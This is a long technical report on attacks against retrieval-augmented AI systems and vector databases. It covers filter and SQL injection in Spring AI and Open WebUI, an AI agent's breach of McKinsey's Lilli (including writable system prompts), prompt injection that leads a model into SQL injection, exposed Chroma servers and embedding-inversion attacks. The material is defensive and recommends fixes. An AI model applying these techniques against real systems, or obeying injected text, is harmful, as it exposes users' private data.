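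Spring AI, a Java framework, needed several security fixes. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026), published in March, reports that logged-in users could bypass tenant and role restrictions by putting special characters in a filter value. After that flaw was fixed, Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* (2026) showed in April that attackers could also exploit the name of a filter field. In Tenable's demonstration, a normal search returned one tenant's two documents, an altered search returned all five documents belonging to three tenants, and another request deleted all five. In June, Spring's *CVE-2026-47835* (2026) reported a related flaw in the connectors for three more databases.

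Field names are harder to protect than values because a query parameter can normally replace a value but not a column name. A developer who correctly replaces every value with a question mark may still insert a field name such as `topic` as plain text, and if that name comes from the request, the user can change it. The remedy is to accept only names on a fixed list, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50596* recommends as a workaround for the same kind of flaw in another Java library, LangChain4j.

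An injection can also defeat a permission check that runs before the query. After Open WebUI added the checks missing from its search paths, Corgea's *RAG ACL Bypass in Milvus Multitenancy Mode* described a way around them. The new check compared the requested collection's name with a list of known knowledge bases, but it allowed unknown names because the software also used temporary collections that were not on the list. An attacker could therefore send a filter fragment in place of a name. The check let it through, and the database then interpreted it as a condition that matched other users' private chunks. The attack worked only where Open WebUI stored several users' data together in the Milvus database, which was not the default.

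### McKinsey's Lilli

On March 9, 2026, the security startup CodeWall published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which reports that an endpoint in McKinsey's assistant, Lilli, required no login and had an injection flaw. The consulting firm built Lilli for its more than 43,000 employees.

CodeWall's AI agent started without an account. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to a database. The code passed the values safely as parameters, but it inserted the field names from the request directly into the SQL text. The database's error messages repeated those names, from which the agent inferred that it could influence the query. After 15 attempts, it was receiving live data.

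CodeWall says it gained read and write access to the whole production database within two hours. It reports finding 46.5 million chat messages in plain text and 3.68 million chunks of McKinsey's documents. Its account lists the chunks among findings "beyond the database" and doesn't explain exactly how the agent reached them. If that figure is right, an extraction attack through the chat window would need at least 736,000 questions to collect all the chunks, at five new chunks per question. CodeWall puts Lilli's entire traffic at just over 500,000 prompts a month.

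McKinsey told The Stack that it had confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours. It said an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information. CodeWall also claimed to have found 728,000 sensitive file names. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to the firm said the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk".

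McKinsey's statements are compatible with much of CodeWall's account. CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could have read, while McKinsey addresses only what client information anyone actually read. Storing the files elsewhere also wouldn't protect text that an indexer had already copied into chunks.

The flaw is well established, since McKinsey confirmed and repaired it, but the extent of the exposure is less certain. CodeWall was looking for customers, and its founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact requests it used. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended his post before it appeared.

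The agent could apparently also write to the database, which stored Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions for its models. CodeWall says a single command could have changed them. An attacker could have told the model to give bad advice or ignore its restrictions, so a flaw in the back end can also compromise the model. CodeWall's claim that such a change would leave no log trail is too strong, because a database can log changes to its tables. A simpler precaution is to store the prompts where the search endpoints have no write permission.

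Price said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the injection flaw for more than two years, and that OWASP ZAP, a common scanner, also missed it. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that an interface is safe. Requiring a login on all 22 endpoints would have stopped an outsider from reaching the flaw, even if nobody had found it.

### Queries that the model writes

Some assistants also use text-to-SQL to answer questions from tables, such as how many pumps failed last year. Parameters keep an attacker from slipping a command into a value, but they don't help here because the model writes the whole command and the user can ask for the one she wants.

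*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) was an early study of how prompt injection can lead to SQL injection in applications built with LangChain, a library that connects models to databases and other tools. It found these applications highly susceptible and proposed four defenses that developers could add to LangChain. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a chatbot whose database account could access every table and run any type of command. An outside visitor without a database account could use those rights by typing a request in plain language.

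The company could instruct the model to add `department = 'engineering'` to each query, but then the restriction depends on the model's obedience. A program could add the condition to the end of the model's query instead. That can fail even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the engineer asks about pay and pensions:

```
WHERE topic = 'pay' OR topic = 'pensions' AND department = 'engineering'
```

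SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the department condition restricts only the pensions half, and the query returns every department's documents about pay. Parentheses would fix this query, but the model could still write one that reads a second table, which the added condition doesn't restrict.

The restriction therefore has to be in place before the model's query runs. The database can give the model access to a view, a virtual table that contains only the rows the engineer may read, and deny it access to the original tables. Row-level security has much the same effect. With either method, the model's query can include any condition and still return only permitted rows.

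The retrieval service commonly connects to the database under one account and records the current user's department in a session setting, which the database uses to filter rows. In PostgreSQL, an ordinary SELECT query can call a function that changes such settings, so a model under an attacker's control could set the department to "hr" and search again. Giving each group a separate database login, with permission only to read that group's rows, prevents this and also blocks commands that change or delete data.

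The example company can avoid most of this. To search documents, the model needs to supply only search terms, which a program can put into a fixed, parameterized query. The company would need model-written SQL only for questions that involve counting or calculating.

### Classic flaws and their RAG forms

The table uses the names from OWASP's lists for web applications, programming interfaces and language models.

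| OWASP's name | Form in a RAG system | What the attacker needs | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken object level authorization | A citation link or file search returns a chunk without checking the reader's rights | A chunk, file or collection identifier | Check permission on every path to the text |
| Broken access control | The search uses the department named in the request | Another department's name | Take the department from the verified token |
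| Broken authentication | A search or logging endpoint answers anyone | The endpoint's address | Refuse requests without a token by default |
| Injection | User text changes a metadata filter or SQL query | A value or field name that the code inserts as text | Parameters for values, a fixed list for names |
| Prompt injection | Text in a chunk or question steers the model | A way to get text into the context | No complete repair; limit what the model can reach |

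### Where the comparison fails

If a semantic search endpoint lacks a permission check, an engineer can get a restricted memo about raises just by searching for that subject. She doesn't need the memo's identifier, as she would at a document endpoint, where a random identifier at least delays an attacker who hasn't seen it. Search results also tend to include document identifiers for citations, so an unchecked search could give her the ones she needs to exploit other endpoints.

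The document endpoint is a better target than the search endpoint for copying a whole collection of numbered chunks, because it returns each chunk only once. But an attacker who wants one secret will do better with the search endpoint. A company that uses random identifiers and has time to review only one endpoint should start with search.

SQL injection and prompt injection also differ in how well they can be fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, calls the comparison dangerous because it may lead developers to expect a fix that doesn't exist. A parameterized query keeps the command separate from the data, but a language model has no built-in way to do this. David C concludes that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

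He also says that SQL injection is now rare in websites because of better defaults. The flaws in LlamaIndex, Spring AI, LangChain4j and Lilli show that it can return when developers build a new kind of software, even though Lilli's developers had used parameters for the values. A programmer could write and test a repair for each of those flaws. Blocking known attack phrases in a prompt doesn't give the same assurance, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly.

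David C therefore recommends using ordinary code outside the model to restrict what the system can do. He favors a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its rights should drop to that person's. At the example company, an HR officer's question might retrieve a document written by an engineer. Any further searches for that answer could then return only the 6,000 chunks open to all staff, since those are the only ones both people may read. Instructions hidden in the engineer's document couldn't make the model fetch the salary memo.

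The rule would also hinder the officer whenever she needed the memo and a colleague's document for the same answer. And it can't protect text already in the context, so it would come too late if the first search returned the engineer's document and the memo together. To prevent that, the service would have to keep documents from less trusted authors out of any search that also returns HR's chunks.

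## Direct access to the vector database

The retrieval service checks permissions only on requests that pass through it. An attacker who connects directly to the vector database bypasses those checks and can read whatever the connection allows. The service's own connection can read all 10,000 chunks because it is used to answer every employee's questions, so anyone who obtains a connection with the same rights can read them all too.

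### What a copy contains

A vector database can list its records as well as search them. A search returns the 5 chunks that best match a question, while a listing returns every chunk once and needs no question. An attacker who can list the records therefore doesn't have to think of good questions and never receives the repeated chunks that slow down an extraction attack.

The copy is also small. If each embedding consists of 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes and each chunk has about 2,000 characters of text, the example company's database holds roughly

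$$10{,}000 \times (4\text{ kB} + 2\text{ kB}) = 60\text{ MB}.$$

A 100-megabit connection can transfer that in about five seconds. Through the chat window, the engineer would have needed about 30 hours to collect 90 percent of the chunks she was allowed to read.

The metadata records where each chunk came from and, if the company copies its ACLs into the index, who may read it. An attacker with direct access to the database bypasses these ACLs but can use them to see which chunks the company wanted to protect. An attacker short of time can sort by that field and start with the 1,000 chunks that only HR may open.

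Many connections also allow writing. The security company UpGuard (2025) demonstrated attacks on an open database by uploading misleading documents, removing correct ones and replacing others with text that sent readers to an attacker's site. Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* describes a subtler attack that alters only the embeddings. The text of every chunk still looks right to an administrator, but the search returns the wrong chunks. An intruder could also add the all-staff group to the ACL fields of the salary memo's eight chunks. The assistant would then show the memo to any employee who asked about raises, even though the permission filter was working correctly.

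### Ways in

The main routes differ in whether the attacker needs a network path to the database and whether he needs a credential.

| Route | Network path to the database | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authentication | Needed | Not needed |
| Leaked key | Needed | The leaked key |
| Flaw in the database software | Needed | Depends on the flaw |
| Stolen backup | Not needed | Whatever protects the backup's storage |

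Missing authentication is often the default setting. Chroma, for example, doesn't require a login unless the operator turns on authentication, although its documentation highly recommends doing so for public deployments. This default is convenient for a developer trying Chroma on a laptop, but it becomes dangerous when the developer moves the same setup to a server with a public address.

Anyone who has a database key can use it, and keys end up in source code, configuration files and chat messages. Legit Security found 959 servers on the internet running Flowise, a tool for building language model applications with little programming, and 438 of them had a flaw that let callers skip the login. It collected a couple of dozen secrets from these servers, including keys for Pinecone, a hosted vector database. Such a key can open the database even if the database itself is configured correctly.

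Backups get less attention, but a backup holds the whole collection in one file. Someone who copies that file can load it into a database on their own computer, with no login or permission filter. The backup may also contain documents that the company has since deleted.

### How many databases are exposed

Security companies have searched the internet for open vector databases, but they report their results in ways that are hard to compare.

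| Survey | Date | Products | Databases found | Databases with sensitive or private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | April 2025 | Chroma | 1,170 reachable, of which 406 returned data | Not counted; most of the 406 held little of interest |
| Legit Security | 2024 | Several, including Weaviate and Qdrant | Total not given | About 30 |
| Orca Security | Not given | Several | "Multiple" | Not counted |

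UpGuard's survey is the only one with a usable denominator. UpGuard requested a list of collections (Chroma's name for groups of documents) from each of the 1,170 databases, then requested their contents. Of these databases, 406 (35 percent) returned data. The rest returned an authentication error or were empty. An empty database may also lack a login, so the share without authentication could be higher than UpGuard's "about one-third".

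UpGuard found that most of the 406 databases were used for basic experiments and had little unique data. If "most" means more than half, fewer than 203 of the 1,170, or under 18 percent, contained substantial data. Much of that data was the kind of information companies publish on their websites, such as the amenities of rental apartments.

Legit Security had earlier searched for databases with tools that find publicly accessible services, and checked whether each one required a login and allowed its data to be read. It found about 30 servers with corporate or private data, including one from an engineering services firm with private emails and one from an industrial equipment company with customers' personal details and purchases. Reading this data did not require exploiting a software flaw. Without the total number of servers, though, it is impossible to tell how common the problem was.

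Orca Security gives no numbers, but it describes the most serious case. A company had indexed its support tickets, some of which contained passwords that customers had included so that support staff could investigate a problem. Orca's researchers used these passwords to sign in to customer accounts on other platforms. The company may have thought of the database as a help desk archive, and the customers had no way of knowing that their passwords were in a search index.

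All of these companies sell security products and naturally publish the alarming examples. UpGuard does say that exposed Chroma databases are much less common than exposed databases of older kinds. Orca makes its comparison with MongoDB, an older database product. Researchers found tens of thousands of open MongoDB installations in 2017. UpGuard's count is 18 months old, and vector databases have spread since.

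UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes one exposed Chroma database in detail. It belonged to My Jedai, a very small Russian company whose customers upload documents to make their own chatbots. The database had 341 collections. Random sampling turned up mystical doctrine, relationship advice and technical support, so the researchers searched for "gmail.com" instead. They found survey responses from designers who work with Canva, an Australian design company. The responses included 571 different email addresses and comments on how satisfied the designers were. My Jedai secured the database the day after UpGuard notified it.

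UpGuard could not work out why Canva's survey was there. Some other collections contained work chats with links to Google Drive files that anyone with the link could open. Someone who copied those chats might therefore have obtained files that were never in the database.

The case also shows that dividing a database into collections does little to protect the data when the database has no login. Each of My Jedai's customers had their own collections, but one missing setting exposed them all.

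### The unpatched flaw in Chroma

Authentication doesn't help if the server performs dangerous operations before checking who sent the request. In May 2026, Tonglet, of the security company HiddenLayer, disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2026-45829, in Chroma's Python server (*ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, 2026).

An attacker who can reach the server over the network can run their own code on it without an account. The server checks the attacker's credentials and rejects the request only after the code has run, so an administrator reading the logs sees what looks like a failed call.

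The attacker then has the rights of the server process. According to Tonglet, this exposes environment variables, API keys, other secrets that the process can reach and all the data on disk. This is worse than an open database, because the attacker can also take keys to other systems, possibly including the embedding provider. Row-level rules and tenant names don't protect the records, because the attacker can read the database files directly. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45829* gives the flaw a preliminary severity score of 10 out of 10.

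Tonglet writes that 73 percent of the Chroma installations he found on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range in which the flaw exists. The share at risk must be lower, because the 73 percent includes installations running Chroma's Rust server, which doesn't have the flaw. Chroma's official container images have used that server since version 1.0.0.

HiddenLayer first wrote to Chroma on February 17, 2026. It tried other email addresses a week later, contacted an industry body for sharing security information in March, and tried all of these channels again in April, along with social media. Its account, published in May, records no response.

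The flaw still appears to be unfixed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026), a June 29 entry in a public database of software flaws, lists every Chroma version from 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected and names no fixed version. A later entry for a related flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026), still listed 1.5.9 as the last affected version on September 10. Chroma may have released a fix since then, so operators should check the current release notes.

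Tonglet recommends using the Rust server, or letting only trusted machines connect to the Python one. Neither measure requires a patch. A company that put its Python server on the public internet and relied on the login to protect it should assume that someone may already have got in, because the flaw was public for months.

### Recovering text from embeddings

If the example company keeps only embeddings and chunk numbers in the vector database and stores the text somewhere else, under a different key, a thief who copies the database gets 10,000 lists of numbers and no text. Orca warns against dismissing such data as "just embeddings", mainly because the text is usually stored with them. However, the embeddings alone can also reveal a lot.

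The best-known method comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It needs access to the embedding model, which anyone can usually rent or download, and works by repeated correction:

1. A model trained for the purpose reads the stolen embedding $e$ and proposes a text $x_0$.
2. The attacker runs $x_0$ through the embedding model $\phi$, which gives the guess's own embedding.
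3. A second trained model compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess to bring them closer.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the guess stops improving.

If $C$ is the correcting model, each round computes

$$x_{t+1} = C\big(e,\ x_t,\ \phi(x_t)\big).$$

For example, the first guess for a stolen chunk might be "The company will increase pay next year." If its embedding is close to the chunk's embedding, the correcting model might use the difference between them to replace "pay" with "salaries" and add a mention of engineers.

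Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92 percent of texts that were 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). When texts ran up to 128 tokens, exact recovery was rare, but the guesses still shared much of the original wording. The documents in Red Hat's permission study were about 512 tokens each, 16 times the length at which the method worked best.

Developers train embedding models to put texts with similar meanings close together, which does little to make them preserve the exact wording of a long passage. The embedding has enough space for that wording. Claude Shannon's experiments put the information in English text at around one bit per character, so a 2,000-character chunk would need only about 2,000 bits, while an embedding of 1,024 four-byte numbers has room for 32,768.

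An attacker may also not know which embedding model the company used. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without having any text embedded by both models. The translations preserved enough information to classify the documents and infer facts about them. This is far less than a readable copy, but it means that keeping the model's name secret offers little protection.

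Long documents are more vulnerable when the attacker knows most of the text. Suppose HR sends all 100 employees the same letter, with only the name and the salary changed, and each letter fits in one chunk. An engineer who steals the embeddings has her own letter as a template. If salaries run from 30,000 to 100,000 in steps of 500, there are 141 possible values, and she can embed all

$$100 \times 141 = 14{,}100$$

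possible letters and compare them with the stolen embeddings. A correct guess should match almost perfectly, even though letters with different salaries lie very close together. She couldn't do this through the chat window, which never shows her the embeddings of chunks she isn't allowed to read.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that whoever reads the vector database reads the corpus. This is literally true when the database stores the text, as most do. If a thief gets only the embeddings, the evidence supports the warning for short passages and predictable documents. From a memo of eight long chunks, the thief would more likely learn the subject and some of the details than the full text. Storing the text separately is still useful, but the company should protect the embeddings as carefully as the documents.

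### Networks, keys and separate databases

A private network gives the database an address that only the company's own machines can reach. This stops an attacker on the internet from using three of the four routes in the first table, including flaws that nobody has discovered yet. If My Jedai had put its database on a private network, a scan of the internet would not have found it, whether or not it required a login. For most companies this is the first thing to do, because only the retrieval service, the indexer and a few administrators' programs need to connect. Vendors are making it easier. Chroma's *Changelog*, for example, lists private networking among its new features for January 2026.

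It does not stop an attacker who is already on one of those machines. Someone who takes over the retrieval service has both a permitted network path and the service's key. Authentication inside the network at least stops an intruder on another machine, such as a forgotten test server.

The company can also limit what each key allows. The retrieval service only needs to search and read, while the indexer needs to write. If the retrieval service has a read-only key, an intruder there can copy the collection but can't plant documents or change ACL fields. Some databases can also issue a key that permits searching but not listing, so a thief would have to extract documents through search queries.

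A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in last year's source code. Short expiry does little against an attacker who steals a working key, because copying the example company's whole collection takes only about five seconds.

Separate databases with separate keys limit how much one stolen key exposes. Separate indexes inside one database, which some operators build to improve search, don't have this effect if the same key opens them all. The example company could put the 6,000 chunks for all staff, the 3,000 for engineering and the 1,000 for HR in three databases with three keys. A stolen engineering key would then expose 3,000 chunks instead of 10,000. But if one retrieval service holds all three keys, an intruder in that service still gets everything. To protect HR's chunks from such an intruder, the company would have to run a second copy of the service for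 HR, on its own machine and with the only copy of the HR key. That may be worth the trouble for one small department with the most sensitive documents.

Narrow keys also depend on the software that enforces them, and Chroma's Python server had two flaws that undermined them. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) reports that the operator can't switch off the older interface, which passes no tenant name to the permission check. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a related flaw, still open in September, that lets a user with permission to update a single collection run code on the server and so reach every other collection. Giving each tenant a narrow key would therefore have been little better than giving them all the same key. Separate databases on separate servers would have contained both flaws,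 because a takeover of the engineering server would not have exposed the files on HR's.

### Why encryption at rest isn't enough

Encryption at rest means that the database encrypts the files it writes to disk. Someone who steals the disk or copies an encrypted backup can't read the chunks without the key. The company should store the key separately from the backups.

Encrypting the disk doesn't stop someone with stolen credentials from reading the documents. When a caller with valid credentials requests a chunk, the database reads it from disk, decrypts it and returns the text, as it does for the retrieval service. It has no way to detect that the credentials were stolen. Disk encryption would not have changed how an open database responded to UpGuard's scan either. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the data is decrypted at the thief's end.

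An attacker who runs code inside the database process, as the Chroma flaw allows, is in a similar position. The process has to decrypt the data to search it, so the attacker can read the decrypted text in memory or use the process's access to the key.

Some providers let customers manage the encryption key, and Chroma added this in December 2025. A customer who leaves the provider, or learns of a breach there, can withdraw the key to make the remaining copies unreadable. Until then, the database still decrypts the data for every caller.

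To keep the text from the database server, the company has to encrypt each chunk before storing it and keep the encryption key elsewhere, for example in the retrieval service. The database then returns encrypted text, which a thief who has only the database key can't read. But ordinary encryption would destroy the meaningful distances between embeddings, which the database needs for search. Many designs therefore leave the embeddings unencrypted, and a thief might be able to reconstruct text from them.

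### Searching encrypted embeddings

Encrypted vector search is meant to protect data from anyone with direct access to the vector database. One method, distance-comparison-preserving encryption, encrypts the embeddings but still lets the server work out which of two records is closer to an encrypted question. The retrieval service encrypts the question, the server returns the encrypted text of the nearest records, and the service decrypts it, so the server handles no readable text, questions or embeddings.

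In many of these schemes, the server can still see which records it returns. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies what an attacker watching the server could learn from this. The attacker has no keys, submits no queries and changes nothing, and only notes the record numbers returned for each query. These numbers can be arbitrary, as long as each record keeps the same number from one query to the next.

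Records about the same subject tend to appear in the same results. For each record $j$, the attacker collects the set $Q_j$ of questions that returned it, then measures how strongly two records belong together:

$$W_{j\ell} = \frac{|Q_j \cap Q_\ell|}{|Q_j \cup Q_\ell|}.$$

If questions 1 and 2 returned record 17, and questions 1, 2 and 3 returned record 42, the two records share two of three questions and score 2/3. Two records that never appear together score 0. The attacker's program uses many such scores to draw a map of the collection and divide it into groups.

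At this stage the attacker can see that about 300 records belong together, but not whether they concern pay or pumps. To label the groups, the attack, called SAGE, uses either the categories of a few records he already knows or a rough idea of how common each category is. For a hospital, he might get that rough idea from public statistics on diagnoses.

When the categories of 1 percent of the records were known in advance, SAGE assigned the right category to an average of 84.3 percent of records in the easiest of four collections. In the other three, it was right for 64.9, 47.0 and 27.8 percent. When only the proportions of the categories were known, it was right for 66.9 percent of the records in AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, where random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. It also identified the category of 68.1 percent of the questions asked. On Yahoo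 Answers, a set of questions and answers on more varied topics, its accuracy on records fell to 36.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues say that the results with only the proportions known varied substantially between runs and between collections.

SAGE recovers a category such as "cardiology" or "sport", not a sentence from any document. That can still be a serious leak for a clinic, because the category of a patient's record may be the diagnosis. The example company would mind less if an intruder learned that a group of records concerned pay, though an intruder who could recognize a sudden run of questions about redundancy law would learn something from it.

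The assumption about known records may also be hard to meet in a company. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a search service for scientific papers that keeps the papers' public identifiers, so anyone can look up their subjects. In the example company, 1 percent is 100 chunks, and an outsider would have no obvious way to match that many internal record numbers to subjects. An engineer who could watch the server might be able to match them by noting the numbers in her own citations.

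Other schemes use private information retrieval or similar techniques to hide which records the server returns, but they need more computation, more communication or a more complicated installation. For most companies, the leak that SAGE exploits is a minor problem compared with storing plain text, which an intruder on the server can read in full.

Encrypted search also gives the retrieval service a key to protect. The key decrypts the chunks, and the service has permission to fetch all of them, so an attacker who takes over the service can still read the whole collection. The encryption mainly protects against the database host and anyone who breaks into its systems, so it matters most to companies that rent their vector database.
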